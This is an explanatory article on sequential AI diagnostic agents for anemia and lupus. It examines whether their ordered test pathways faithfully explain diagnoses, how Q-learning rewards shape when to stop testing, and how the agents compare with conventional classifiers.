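# Step-by-step AI diagnosis: whether the pathway explains the decision, and whether many pathways can be combined into clinical guidance

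## Diagnosis as a sequence of tests, and the claim that the sequence explains it

In step-by-step AI diagnosis, an AI system starts with little or no information about a patient, requests a test, receives the result, and then either requests another test or names a diagnosis. Researchers call such a system an agent, meaning that it chooses actions one after another. A diagnostic pathway is the ordered list of tests the agent requested for one patient, with the results and the final diagnosis. Some agents learn from patient records by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards or penalties. Others are language models, which request tests in a dialogue and can write out reasons as they go.

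Some developers of these systems claim that the pathway also explains the diagnosis, and that the combined pathways of many patients begin to look like a clinical guideline.

### One patient, two ways to a diagnosis

Anemia is a shortage of healthy red blood cells. It has many causes, and doctors tell them apart largely by blood tests. Muyama, Neuraz and Coulet (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Personalized Diagnostic Decision Pathways Using Electronic Health Records*, printed the record of one anemic man. The man does not exist. The team, which works in Paris, generated 70,000 anemia records by computer and gave nearly all of them a diagnosis with a decision tree, a branching series of questions about test results that it adapted from published medical guidance. Along that tree, this patient's work-up takes three tests:

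| Step | Request | Result | Reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen | 9.0 g/dl | Below the threshold for men (13) and for women (12), so the patient has anemia |
| 2 | Mean corpuscular volume (MCV), the average size of the red cells | 103.4 fl | Above 100, so the cells are too large |
| 3 | Segmented neutrophils, a type of white blood cell | 3.5 | Above zero, which in this dataset rules out "unspecified anemia" |
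| 4 | Diagnosis | Vitamin B12 or folate deficiency anemia | |

The full record holds fifteen values, among them cholesterol, copper and glucose, which the team put in because they have no bearing on anemia. A conventional classifier takes in the whole record at once and returns a label, here "Vitamin B12/Folate deficiency anemia". With most classifiers the doctor who receives that label learns nothing about which of the fifteen values mattered. The pathway shows three that the system asked for and, by omission, twelve that it did not. One of those twelve is a transferrin saturation of 13 percent, low enough to make many doctors think of iron deficiency as well. (Here it is an accident of the random numbers, but real records contain such things too.)

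*CDPR* (2026), a method for training diagnostic agents to keep the cost of tests down, puts the contrast in symbols. After $t$ tests the agent has the state

$$s_t = (x_0, (a_0, o_0), \dots, (a_{t-1}, o_{t-1}))$$

where $x_0$ is what the doctor knew at the start, $a_i$ is a test and $o_i$ is its result. A one-shot classifier gets the complete case. An agent gets only $s_t$, and has to decide each time whether $s_t$ is enough. Two agents can therefore reach the same correct diagnosis by very different routes, one with a few well-chosen tests and the other with a string of redundant or needlessly expensive ones. A measure of accuracy gives both the same score.

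Working step by step does not by itself make a system more accurate. In *Prompting Large Language Models for Supporting the Differential Diagnosis of Anemia*, Castagnari, Muyama and Coulet (2024) gave language models the same kind of synthetic patients in a "plain" format, which supplied every result at once, and a "sequential" format, in which the model had to ask for results one by one. With the same supporting material in the prompt, GPT-4 rose from 92.8 percent correct in the plain format to 98.4 percent in the sequential, while LLaMA-3 fell from 72.5 to 61.4 percent. The exact figures matter little, because both models are long superseded and the team ran each experiment only once, on 250 patients for GPT-4 and 1,000 for LLaMA-3. But the opposite changes in accuracy suggest that the case for the sequential format has to rest largely on the pathway itself.

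### The two claims

Muyama and colleagues argue that the pathways are explainable. They write that a reader can use the order of the tests and their values to understand "why a particular diagnosis is reached or why a new exam is ordered", "in a way that is similar to clinician reasoning".

The team's other claim is about combining pathways. After training an agent, the team ran it on patients held back for testing and merged the resulting pathways into "a data structure somewhat similar to diagnosis guidelines". For anemia, this was a Sankey diagram, a flow chart in which the width of each band shows how many patients passed along it. The team suggests that such summaries could cover groups of uncommon patients whom current guidelines leave out, and could provide ideas for additions to those guidelines.

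"Somewhat similar" is a cautious phrase, and the claim of explanation also became more cautious. Muyama and colleagues called the pathways "self-explanatory" in the preprint's abstract, but "explainable" in the abstract of the version published in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*. "Explainable" is the better word, because "self-explanatory" implies that a reader needs nothing beyond the list of tests. In the preprint, they also apply "self-explanatory" to one of the conventional classifiers, the decision tree, where it is accurate because a patient's path through the tree is the whole computation that produced the label. The agent's pathway comes from a neural network that scores every possible next action at every step, and the list of tests contains neither the scores nor what produced them.

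In an earlier paper from the same team, *Extracting Diagnosis Pathways from Electronic Health Records using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Muyama, Neuraz and Coulet (2023) made the slightly different claim that a pathway can "both guide and explain the decision process". Guidance suggests the next step for a patient whose diagnosis is still open, and a good suggestion is useful even if nobody knows where it came from. An explanation is about a decision the system has already made, and it can be wrong about that decision even when the decision was right.

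### Why learn pathways from data

A clinical guideline is a set of recommendations for care that a medical society or similar body issues after reviewing the evidence. A diagnostic guideline specifies which findings clinicians should collect, in what order, and what to conclude from them.

Muyama and colleagues want pathways learned from data because data might make up for weaknesses in guidelines. Panels of experts write guidelines for the majority of patients, so they may mislead a doctor whose patient is old or has several diseases. Guidelines are also slow and expensive to produce, so nobody can write one for every disease. Revisions often come only after several years, which is too slow for a new laboratory test or a new disease such as COVID-19. Hospitals already store test results and diagnoses for large numbers of patients, and a program that learned from those records might offer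 guidance where no guideline exists. Muyama and colleagues also hope that it would reduce irrelevant tests, though they put more weight on better diagnoses for unusual patients. Télécom Paris' *Data- and knowledge-driven approaches for step-by-step guidance to differential diagnosis* makes the same criticism of guidelines. It is the abstract of an October 2025 seminar that compared reinforcement learning with language models on anemia and lupus, an autoimmune disease.

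The complaint is fair, but learning from records will not necessarily do better for these patients. Because there are few unusual patients, they seldom appear in hospital data and guideline writers pay them little attention. Muyama and colleagues chose anemia partly because it is common, so records would be plentiful. With rare diseases in mind, they also tried smaller training sets and found that the agent's performance became less stable as the data shrank.

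Criticism of label-predicting AI also came from within medicine. In *Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence for Diagnosis*, published in the medical journal JAMA in 2021, Adler-Milstein, Chen and Dhaliwal argued that diagnostic AI had disappointed partly because its makers concentrated on predicting the final label, when clinicians need help with the gradual refinement that comes before it. They called instead for "wayfinding", in which AI interprets the context and gives cues that guide the diagnostician. According to a passage quoted in ACDIS's *Next-generation AI should shift from diagnostic predicting to "wayfinding"*, tools that skip the decisions along the way "are unlikely to garner the trust of clinicians".

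Muyama and colleagues cite this call as describing the step-by-step guidance they want, but their anemia agent meets only part of it. *The Future of AI for Diagnosis*, an account of the JAMA article written for Adler-Milstein's university, describes software that helps clinicians see where they are and which paths would reduce uncertainty most, while "the clinician still analyzes data and makes decisions". The anemia agent chooses every test and then names the disease. A doctor could use it as an adviser and overrule it at any step, but the pathways in the study record the agent working alone.

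### What it means to explain a diagnosis

The argument over whether a pathway explains anything began well before neural networks were used in medicine. In 1979 William Swartout, then at MIT, asked medical students and fellows to try a program that recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous if the dose is slightly too high. They were to ask questions aloud as they arose, and Swartout tried to answer them. One user asked why the program recommended lowering the dose for a while. Swartout explained that the patient was going to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to the drug.

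The program could not have given that answer. Like most such programs, it could print a trace, a record of what it did. If a patient's blood calcium was above 10, for example, the trace would show that the program had set a reduction factor to 0.75. It could not supply a justification, the medical reason for that step. High calcium makes the heart more prone to dangerous rhythms, and digitalis does the same, so a patient with high calcium needs less of the drug. Swartout pointed out in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (1981) that the programmer needs this knowledge to write the program but the program does not need it to run, just as a cook can bake a good cake without knowing what the baking powder is for.

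A diagnostic pathway is a trace of the steps taken to reach a diagnosis. For the anemic man, it lists three tests, their results and the diagnosis. It leaves out the reason for the second step, which is that a lack of vitamin B12 or folate disturbs cell division in the bone marrow, so that red cells grow too large. A hematologist supplies this reason without noticing, which may be why the list feels like an explanation, but a medical student might see only a list.

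Later systems keep far more complete traces. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) describes a system that chooses at each round between further examinations and a final diagnosis, for at most 30 actions. The system also scores whether the findings so far are enough to name the main diagnosis with high confidence. An auditor can use its log to rebuild the state at each decision, which helps when investigating a mistake, but the medical reasons for each decision have to come from another source.

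In research on language software, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output, from its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. Suppose a language model diagnoses B12 deficiency and writes that it based the diagnosis on the patient's large red cells. If the model would have given the same diagnosis for cells of normal size, the explanation is unfaithful. A hematologist may still find it plausible, because textbooks associate large red cells with B12 deficiency.

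This case is awkward because the explanation would also be a good justification. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), a study of models that answer questions about images, adopts a definition that guards against confusing the two. A sound argument for the right answer exists however a model reached that answer, so the argument's soundness is not evidence of faithfulness. Accuracy is not evidence of it either. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) concludes that anyone grading such models has to score faithfulness separately, since an answer can be complete and correct without depending on the reasoning written beside it. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), which examined three commercial language models on medical tasks, also separates faithfulness from accuracy.

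Even when a diagnosis is correct, its explanation matters for the next patient, because clinicians use explanations to judge when to trust a system. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) warns that a fluent explanation with no causal connection to the answer may encourage unsafe generalizations in unfamiliar cases. For example, a doctor who believes that the system uses cell size will rely on the system for patients whose diagnosis depends on cell size.

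Jacovi and Goldberg add two cautions that apply directly to pathways. First, some developers claim that a model is "inherently interpretable", meaning that its design makes its workings readable, and Jacovi and Goldberg treat this as a claim to test like any other. Second, they expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, because every explanation simplifies. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is for a given task or type of input than classify it as faithful or unfaithful.

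### Three questions to keep apart

A pathway is faithful if it reports what drove the decision. Testing this means experimenting on the system, for instance by changing a test result and seeing whether the diagnosis changes. Asking doctors whether the pathway makes sense cannot settle the question because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, people who could recognize a faithful explanation on sight would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

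Whether reading the pathway helps a clinician depends as much on people as on the system, so it has to be tested with clinicians at work. Jacovi and Goldberg use a hypothetical case to show that an explanation can help users without being faithful. In their example, software highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, because highlighted words would indicate a correct answer, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the software reached it. A faithful pathway can also fail to help. An experienced doctor may learn nothing new from it, or it may make a wrong diagnosis look methodical.

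Merging many pathways would not ensure sound clinical advice, even if each pathway were perfectly faithful. A faithful pathway shows what the agent did for one patient, and a thousand of them show what it usually does, whereas a guideline recommends what clinicians should do, based on evidence about patients. The merged diagram may resemble a guideline because Muyama and colleagues labelled their anemia patients using a decision tree drawn from existing medical guidance. An agent that learned its task well would be expected to reproduce much of that tree.

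## How an agent learns which test to order next

The anemia agent never receives the decision tree used to label its patients. In training, it starts each patient's record with every value hidden, requests values, and then gives a diagnosis. The only feedback it receives is whether that diagnosis matched the label. It must learn which tests to request, and in what order, from that signal alone, over tens of thousands of patients.

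### States, actions and rewards

Muyama and colleagues treat diagnosis as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of choices in sequence. At each step, the agent starts in a state, takes an action, and receives a new state and a reward. Here the state is a list of 17 numbers, one for each item in the record (gender and 16 laboratory values). A position holds the patient's value if the agent has requested that item, and −1 if it has not. After two tests, the state of the anemic man from the previous section has 9.0 in the hemoglobin position, 103.4 in the MCV position and −1 in the other fifteen. The list does not record the order of the requests, so if the agent had asked for MCV first, it would be in the same state and make the same next choice.

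The agent has 25 possible actions. It can request any of the 17 items or give any of eight diagnoses, one of which is "inconclusive". Each episode covers one patient. A diagnosis ends the episode and earns +1 if it matches the label and −1 if it does not. Requesting a new item earns 0, while repeating a request earns −1 and also ends the episode. The team also capped the number of steps.

These rewards contain medical judgments, intended or not. The agent loses 1 point for mistaking iron deficiency for the anemia of chronic disease, and the same for giving "no anemia" for a patient with aplastic anemia, in which the bone marrow fails to make enough blood cells.

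### Learning from the final reward

The agent's policy is the function that maps the state to its next action. The team used Q-learning, which derives a policy from estimates of the action value $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and chooses well afterwards. Given good estimates, the policy is to take the action with the highest estimated value.

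The estimates start out meaningless. After each step, the algorithm moves the old estimate part of the way toward a better-informed one, $y$:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,y, \quad \text{with} \quad y = r_{t+1} + \gamma V_{t+1}$$

Here $r_{t+1}$ is the reward the agent just received, $V_{t+1}$ is the highest estimated action value in the new state, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. The discount factor $\gamma$, which is 0.99 in these studies, makes a reward worth slightly less for each step of delay.

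Suppose the agent estimates the value of requesting segmented neutrophils at 0.20. It requests them and receives a reward of 0. In the new state, its best action is to diagnose B12 or folate deficiency, with an estimated value of 0.90. The better-informed figure is therefore 0.99 × 0.90, or about 0.89, and with $\alpha$ = 0.1 the estimate rises from 0.20 to about 0.27. Over many patients, these updates carry the reward for correct diagnoses back to the tests that made them possible.

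With few states, a table could hold all the estimates. Laboratory values vary continuously, though, so nearly every patient would need new rows. A deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network that takes in the 17 numbers and returns all 25 action values at once. Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to shrink the squared error

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(y - Q_\theta(s_t,a_t)\right)^2\right]$$

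where $y$ is the better-informed estimate from the update formula: the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. A frozen copy of the network supplies that value. The program refreshes this copy only every 10,000 steps, because otherwise the target would move with every adjustment. It also stores up to a million past steps in a memory and trains on samples from it. To keep discovering alternatives, the agent sometimes acts at random, eventually 5 percent of the time.

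The team tested three refinements:

- Double DQN picks the next action with the current network but values it with the frozen copy, which reduces a tendency to overestimate.
- Dueling DQN splits each action value into the value of being in the state and the advantage of that action over the others.
- Prioritized experience replay assigns each stored step a priority and draws high-priority steps from memory more often.

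Prioritized replay made the largest difference to reliability on anemia. Over ten runs from different random starting points, the agent that combined the dueling and double refinements averaged 77.1 percent correct, with a standard deviation of 32 points because some runs failed badly. With prioritized replay added, it averaged 96.3 percent with a standard deviation of 1.3. Muyama and colleagues suggest that replay favors steps with a nonzero reward, which in this task are mostly the diagnoses.

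### When another test is worth its price

The rewards imply a rule for when to stop testing. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent's best available diagnosis is right. Diagnosing now is worth, on average,

$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot(-1) = 2p - 1$$

Now suppose that a further test costs $c$, and that after seeing its result the agent would be right with probability $p'$ on average. Testing and then diagnosing is worth $2p' - 1 - c$. Ignoring the discount, the test pays only if

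$$2p' - 1 - c > 2p - 1, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p' - p > \frac{c}{2}$$

To be worth ordering on its own, a test has to raise expected accuracy by more than half its cost. The same rule applies to a series of tests and their total expected cost, which matters because some tests help only in combination. Q-learning accounts for these combinations because the value of an action includes the rewards expected from later steps.

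The agent never calculates $p$. But if training has gone well, the action value of a diagnosis should be close to $2p-1$, so a value of 0.9 for "iron deficiency" corresponds to a probability of about 95 percent.

The synthetic anemia study set no penalty for ordering a test, so by this rule any test that helps at all is worth ordering and a useless one does no harm. The discount adds a small penalty. With $\gamma$ = 0.99, the gain in accuracy needed to justify the delay is at most half a percentage point. The anemic man, for example, has an MCV of 103.4. The dataset contains about 9,000 patients with B12 or folate deficiency and about 9,000 with "unspecified anemia", and all of them have overly large red cells. Diagnosing either disease now would be right about half the time, which gives an expected value of about 0. Requesting neutrophils and then diagnosing has a value of 0.99. Requesting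 copper, which is irrelevant, before neutrophils lowers the value to 0.98.

To avoid the copper test, the network therefore has to estimate action values to within about a hundredth. This may be why the most accurate agent averaged 4.6 steps per patient, counting the diagnosis as a step, while a program that followed the labelling tree needed 4.0.

For patients from a Paris hospital, Muyama (2024) subtracted $1/(2n)$ from the agent's reward for each test, where $n$ is the number of tests it can request. With $n$ = 11, each test lowers the reward by about 0.045, so under the rule a test must raise the chance of a correct diagnosis by about 2.3 percentage points. Ordering all eleven tests would lower the reward by 0.5, and a correct diagnosis would still earn much more than a wrong one.

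The 2.3-point penalty comes from a formula the designers chose, not from medical evidence, and it is the same for every test. So when a pathway ends after three tests, it means the agent estimated that further testing wouldn't be worth the penalty. With a smaller penalty, the same patient might have had a fourth test.

### Accuracy on synthetic patients

For the lupus study, Muyama and colleagues generated another 70,000 patients and labelled them with a published scoring system instead of a tree. To be labelled as having lupus, a patient must have antinuclear antibodies (antibodies that attack the body's own cell nuclei) and score at least ten points for their findings. Only the highest-scoring finding in each category counts, so a patient with both delirium (2 points) and seizures (5 points) gets 5. The agent chooses among 24 items and two diagnoses.

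In both studies, the team tested on 14,000 held-out patients and compared the agents with ordinary classifiers that received every value at once.

| Method | Anemia, % correct | Lupus, % correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best agent (dueling, with prioritized replay) | 96.6 | 98.8 |
| Learned decision tree | 99.96 | 99.4 |
| Random forest (many trees that vote) | 99.9 | 99.4 |
| Ordinary neural network | 98.0 | 99.9 |
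| Support vector machine | 94.9 | 99.5 |

The agent beat one classifier on anemia and none on lupus. On anemia, its 96.6 percent accuracy meant about 470 wrong diagnoses among the 14,000 patients, compared with about six for the learned tree. The learned tree had an advantage because a decision tree had produced the labels, and many of the agent's errors lay very close to that labelling tree's thresholds. The lupus labels didn't come from a tree, but the learned tree still did slightly better than the agent. Training on anemia also took the agent an hour and 42 minutes, compared with 0.3 seconds for the learned tree.

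This comparison makes the agent harder to justify, because a decision tree also produces a pathway, and that pathway needs no separate explanation. Muyama and colleagues defend the agent by arguing that trees handle imperfect data less well.

To test this, they added gaps and errors to the training data but left the test data unchanged. They created the gaps by deleting values at random, except for a few essential ones such as hemoglobin. To simulate errors in the anemia data, they moved some values close to the tree's thresholds and relabelled a tenth of the anemic patients as "no anemia". In the lupus data, they flipped the diagnoses of some patients.

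When the data had gaps but no errors, every method was less accurate, but the learned tree was still the most accurate for anemia and the ordinary neural network for lupus. (In Muyama and colleagues' 2023 version of the anemia experiment, the agents' accuracy fell most slowly as the gaps increased.) The same two methods were also the most accurate when the data had errors but no gaps. The agents were the most accurate only on anemia data with both gaps and errors, where the learned tree did much worse. On lupus data with both, the agents were slightly less accurate than the neural network and more accurate than every other method.

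So the argument has some support, though less than the word "robustness" suggests. The team attributes the agents' steadiness to neural networks, which often tolerate noisy training data. That seems right, but it means the steadiness doesn't come from working step by step. The ordinary neural network, which received each lupus record whole, beat the agents in every condition with damaged training data. And because the test patients' data were clean, the experiments measured how well a method learns from bad records, not how well it diagnoses a patient whose own results are missing or wrong.

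Results were similarly mixed when training data was scarce. The random forest beat the agent on anemia at every training set size, but the agent beat the random forest on lupus.

### Short and long pathways for lupus

The lupus items range from taking a temperature to a kidney biopsy, so a single penalty for all of them would make little sense. Muyama and colleagues gave each item a weight $c$ based on its invasiveness, waiting time and cost, and set the penalty for requesting it at $1/(\lambda c)$. Easier items have higher weights, with 15 for fever, 11.5 for the antinuclear antibody test and 1 for the biopsy. Raising the scaling factor $\lambda$ lowers every penalty.

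With $\lambda$ = 9, the penalty is 0.007 for asking about fever and 0.11 for a biopsy. The stopping rule therefore requires the fever question to add about 0.4 percentage points of accuracy and the biopsy about 5.6. Pathways grew longer and accuracy rose when the team raised $\lambda$, but setting it too low led the agents to diagnose before they had the necessary findings.

However, the team's headline lupus results all come from $\lambda$ = 9. They differ in the algorithm and in which saved version of the agent the team kept. The team chose either the version with the highest accuracy on validation data or the one with the best combined score, which gives accuracy a weight of 0.9 and a "pathway score" a weight of 0.1.

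| Algorithm (both with prioritized replay) | Version kept | % correct | Average steps, including the diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dueling | Most accurate | 98.8 | 22.1 |
| Dueling | Best combined score | 95.8 | 17.3 |
| Dueling double | Most accurate | 98.4 | 14.4 |
| Dueling double | Best combined score | 96.4 | 9.6 |

At the top of the table, the agent requests about 21 of the 24 items, so it is barely selective. At the bottom, it requests between eight and nine and loses 2.4 points of accuracy.

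By the stopping rule, the reward favors the shorter pathways. It deducts a little under 0.01 on average for each item other than the biopsy, so twelve or thirteen more items would need to add about six points of accuracy to offset a deduction of roughly 0.12. They added only 2.4. The long pathways are in the table because the team chose among saved versions of the agent by accuracy alone. That choice, which has nothing to do with the patient, is part of the reason these pathways contain so many tests.

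The pathway score is also odd because it subtracts the weight $c$ of each requested item, and $c$ is highest for the easiest items. As written, the formula lowers the score fifteen times as much for a question about fever as for a kidney biopsy. The score is a tolerable measure of pathway length, but it doesn't reflect what the patient goes through.

### Patients from a Paris hospital

Muyama and colleagues called the lack of real patients a significant limitation of the synthetic work. The 2024 hospital study addressed this with 1,127 patients. Its agents were not competitive in accuracy, although according to the abstract they "perform competitively with state-of-the-art methods". The best agent diagnosed 77.2 percent correctly, compared with 86.8 percent for a random forest and 81.9 percent for a learned decision tree. A fixed tree defined by experts was correct for 57.0 percent.

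These percentages fit a test group of only 114 patients, of whom the agent got 88 right, the random forest 99 and the expert tree 65. The learned tree's 81.9 percent matches no whole number out of 114, so it may be an average over several runs. The study's total number of patients is also slightly uncertain, since its table of diagnoses adds up to 1,135. With so few test patients, the margin of error on the agent's accuracy is about plus or minus eight points. The gap of eleven patients between the agent and the random forest could be partly luck, but it is in the same direction as in the synthetic results.

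About 58 percent of the patients had no anemia, so a program that always answered "no anemia" would have scored about as well as the expert tree. The agent's twenty-point lead over that tree is therefore weak evidence that learned pathways improve on expert ones.

The learned tree's result matters more because the tree is interpretable and was more accurate than the agent on hospital records, the kind of imperfect data that was supposed to justify using the agent.

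The agent did have the highest F1 score. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of a method's positive diagnoses that are right, and recall, the share of actual cases that it finds. In the synthetic studies, the team calculated F1 for each diagnosis and took the unweighted average, so a rare disease counts as much as a common one. A method can therefore have lower accuracy but a higher F1 than another if it does better on rare diagnoses, which would be a merit in a tool meant for unusual patients.

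Muyama reports an F1 of 63.5 for the agent. XGBoost, another method that combines many trees, reached 61.8. The difference is small for a test group of this size, and the agent's score is the best of six fine-tuned variants, which ranged from 33 to 63.

There is also a mathematical reason for caution. Yu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cost-Effective Medical Diagnosis*, point out that no sum of rewards over individual patients can equal the F1 score. For a yes-or-no diagnosis,

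$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{1 + TP - TN}$$

where $TP$ and $TN$ are the fractions of all patients who are correctly positive and correctly negative. The value of one more correct diagnosis depends on how all the other patients turned out, so a fixed +1 cannot represent it. The hospital agent's rewards of +1 and −1 train it for accuracy minus the cost of tests. It trailed on accuracy, and if its lead on F1 is genuine, it is a by-product.

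### Other agents that choose tests or questions

Yu and colleagues found a way around the problem. They proved that the policies with the best F1 for any given budget are all among those that maximize

$$TN + \lambda\, TP + \rho\, \text{Cost}$$

for some $\lambda \ge 0$ and $\rho \le 0$, and this is an ordinary sum of rewards. They trained agents with 190 combinations of the two numbers and kept the best result at each cost. A hospital could then choose its budget and read off the policy, instead of accepting whatever trade-off a single penalty happened to produce.

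The agents worked with real records and ordered panels of tests with estimated prices in dollars. To detect abnormal ferritin, a sign of iron problems, the agent reached an F1 of 0.624 at an average cost of $62. The best classifier scored 0.627 using all the panels, which cost $290. For predicting acute kidney injury, the agent matched the best classifier (0.495 against 0.494) at a cost of $97 instead of $591.

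Little of that last saving comes from choosing tests step by step. One blood gas panel accounts for $473 of the $591, and a classifier that always used the same two cheap panels scored 0.491 for $92. The agent's advantage over a fixed choice was clearer on ferritin (0.624 against 0.571) and in predicting deaths from sepsis (0.562 against 0.502). Muyama and colleagues criticize this work for not showing the actions at each step, so nobody can judge the pathways.

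Other research trains agents to question patients about symptoms. *Towards Trustworthy Automatic Diagnosis Systems by Emulating Doctors' Reasoning* (Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained on more than a million synthetic patients, whose cases cover 49 diseases. It returns a differential diagnosis, a short list of plausible diseases with probabilities. Besides the usual rewards, it gets a bonus for questions that change its list early in the conversation, for questions that bring the list closer to the correct one later, and for ruling out severe diseases. Its decision to stop resembles the rule above, because training ties the action value of stopping to the quality of the current list.

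The resulting conversations start broad and then narrow, as a doctor's often do. This is at least partly because the designers rewarded that pattern, so the resemblance is not independent evidence that the agent reasons like a doctor. The bonuses also did little to improve the diagnoses. The list of diagnoses scored 94.2 with all the bonuses and 93.1 with none. Training on lists of diseases instead of single diagnoses made far more difference, since an agent trained on single diagnoses scored 30.8.

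Newer work handles the cost of testing more carefully. *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (2026) treats the cost penalty as a way to set a testing budget, so choosing a penalty means choosing how much to spend on average. *Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher* (2026) removes the stopping decision by having every policy test until it has used up the same budget. It also trains a single diagnosing model for all the policies, so any difference in accuracy comes from the choice of tests. Muyama and colleagues' comparisons lack this control, so when their agent does worse than a random forest, it may have ordered the wrong tests or misinterpreted the right ones.

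Training on hospital records is also difficult because a record contains only the tests a doctor ordered. If the agent requests another test, there is no result to show it. *Cost-optimal Sequential Testing via Doubly Robust Q-learning* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this statistically. For each patient, the method estimates how much a further test would change the expected error plus cost, and orders the test only if that total would fall. This is the same stopping rule as before, extended to any measure of error. Since only some patients had the further test, the method gives more weight to those who had it despite being unlikely to get it. If one in five similar patients had the test, each patient who had it counts five times.

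The correction is valid only if doctors chose tests based on what is in the record. A doctor who orders a test because the patient looks unwell, and does not write that down, violates this assumption. Zhou and colleagues report that their method reduced the cost of testing in a group of prostate cancer patients without losing accuracy.

Another solution is to generate the missing results. *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (2025) trains a model to produce a plausible result for any examination of a given patient, then trains the agent in that simulation. The agent can try any test, but what it learns about an examination that few patients had is limited by the accuracy of the simulated results.

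Many of the recent agents are language models. The one in *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) follows written rules much like the anemia agent's. It must request one test at a time, never repeat a test, and always end with a diagnosis. The agent in *TrustMed-RL* (2026) has more choices, with 21 physical examinations, 42 diagnostic tests and eight specialist departments, and it typically makes 20 to 30 decisions per case. It can also end a case by handing it to a human.

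A single reward at the end of so many steps gives little indication of which test helped. *MedAction* (2026) therefore adds rewards for individual tests to the reward for a correct diagnosis. A test earns credit only if, after its result, the model's leading hypothesis is no further from the true disease on a map of medical knowledge than it was before. With this reward, the hypothesis moved further from the true disease after 4.6 percent of tests, compared with 15.2 percent when the model was rewarded for ordering the same tests as the original doctors. The trained 27-billion-parameter model correctly diagnosed 77 percent of cases on one benchmark and 73 percent on a harder one.

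## What an ordered list of tests explains and what it leaves out

Muyama and colleagues argue that a reader can use the tests the agent requested, and their results, to work out why it reached a diagnosis. This is partly true by design.

### A complete list of the patient data

Suppose the trained agent requests hemoglobin, MCV and neutrophils, in that order, for the anemic man and then diagnoses B12 or folate deficiency. A second patient has the same three results but differs in everything else. The agent starts in the same state for every patient and always makes the same choice in the same state, so it requests hemoglobin for both. Both results are 9.0, so the two states still match and the agent requests MCV for both. Their MCV and neutrophil results also match, so the agent gives both patients the same diagnosis.

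So no value outside the pathway could have affected the outcome. The agent never received the man's low transferrin saturation, for example. The same is true of each step. The only facts about the man that could have affected the request for neutrophils were his hemoglobin and MCV results.

Feature scores, a common way to explain a conventional classifier, come with no such guarantee. A program computes them after the classifier has given its answer, assigning each input a number for how much it mattered. The classifier received the man's whole record, so a low score for cholesterol is only an estimate that it mattered little, and that estimate can be wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of such methods, describes a basic check that replaces a trained model's weights with random numbers, which should change the scores substantially. Two methods for explaining image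 classifiers, guided backpropagation and deconvolution, failed this check, so their scores were not explaining what the model had learned. A method can also pass the check and still be uninformative.

The pathway's guarantee holds only if the list includes the results as well as the names of the tests, because two patients can have the same tests and get different diagnoses. *Step-by-Step Guidance to Differential Anemia Diagnosis* (Muyama, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which covers the Paris hospital patients, describes a procedure for generating pathways that stores only the agent's actions. A missing value also counts as a result. For one patient with sickle cell anemia, an inherited disease of the red cells, one version of the hospital agent answered "inconclusive" because the record had no value for haptoglobin, a blood protein.

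The guarantee is also more useful when the list is short, because a shorter list rules out more items. The most accurate lupus agent's pathways rule out only about three of the 24.

The list also leaves out what the agent learned from other patients, because it covers only one patient's data. In the hospital study, the expert-defined tree gave seven patients with sickle cell anemia an inconclusive diagnosis because they had small red cells and their records lacked the next test on the tree, ferritin. The agent diagnosed six of the seven correctly. Muyama and colleagues had the pathways but still had to guess at the reason, which they said was "likely" exposure to similar cases in training. Their hospital is a reference center for sickle cell disease, so the agent may have learned that small red cells often mean sickle cell anemia there. That would be useful at that hospital, but it never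 appears in a pathway because it isn't a test result.

### Order, relevance and cutoffs

It is easy to read a pathway as an argument: the hemoglobin was low, therefore the agent checked cell size, and the cells were large, therefore it checked neutrophils. But the agent's state has no record of order, so once the three results are in, their order cannot be part of the reason for the diagnosis. (This doesn't carry over to language models, which read their earlier requests as a running text.)

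The order of the tests gives some information about how the agent chose them, though less than it seems to. The first request is the same for every patient, so it reflects nothing about this one. The agent requested neutrophils after an MCV of 103.4, so the large cells may have prompted that request, but an agent that requested neutrophils third for every patient would have produced the same list. Distinguishing these possibilities requires knowing what the agent does when the cells are of normal size, which this man's pathway does not show.

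The list also doesn't show how much each result mattered. If the agent had requested copper before neutrophils, copper would be in the pathway whether or not its value changed anything, so being on the list means only that a result could have mattered.

The list also doesn't include cutoffs. A doctor who sees "MCV 103.4" will probably assume the textbook limit of 100 without noticing. But the agent learned its own limit from examples, and the pathway would look the same if that limit were 99 or 102.

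### A near tie

The reason the agent preferred one test to another is in the action values, which the pathway omits. Take a patient with low hemoglobin and small red cells. The likeliest explanations are iron deficiency and the anemia of chronic disease, and two of the tests available to the hospital agent could help. Ferritin reflects the body's iron stores, and C-reactive protein rises with inflammation. Here are invented action values for two agents that have received the same results:

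| Possible action | First agent | Second agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request ferritin | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Request C-reactive protein | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Diagnose iron deficiency now | 0.02 | 0.02 |

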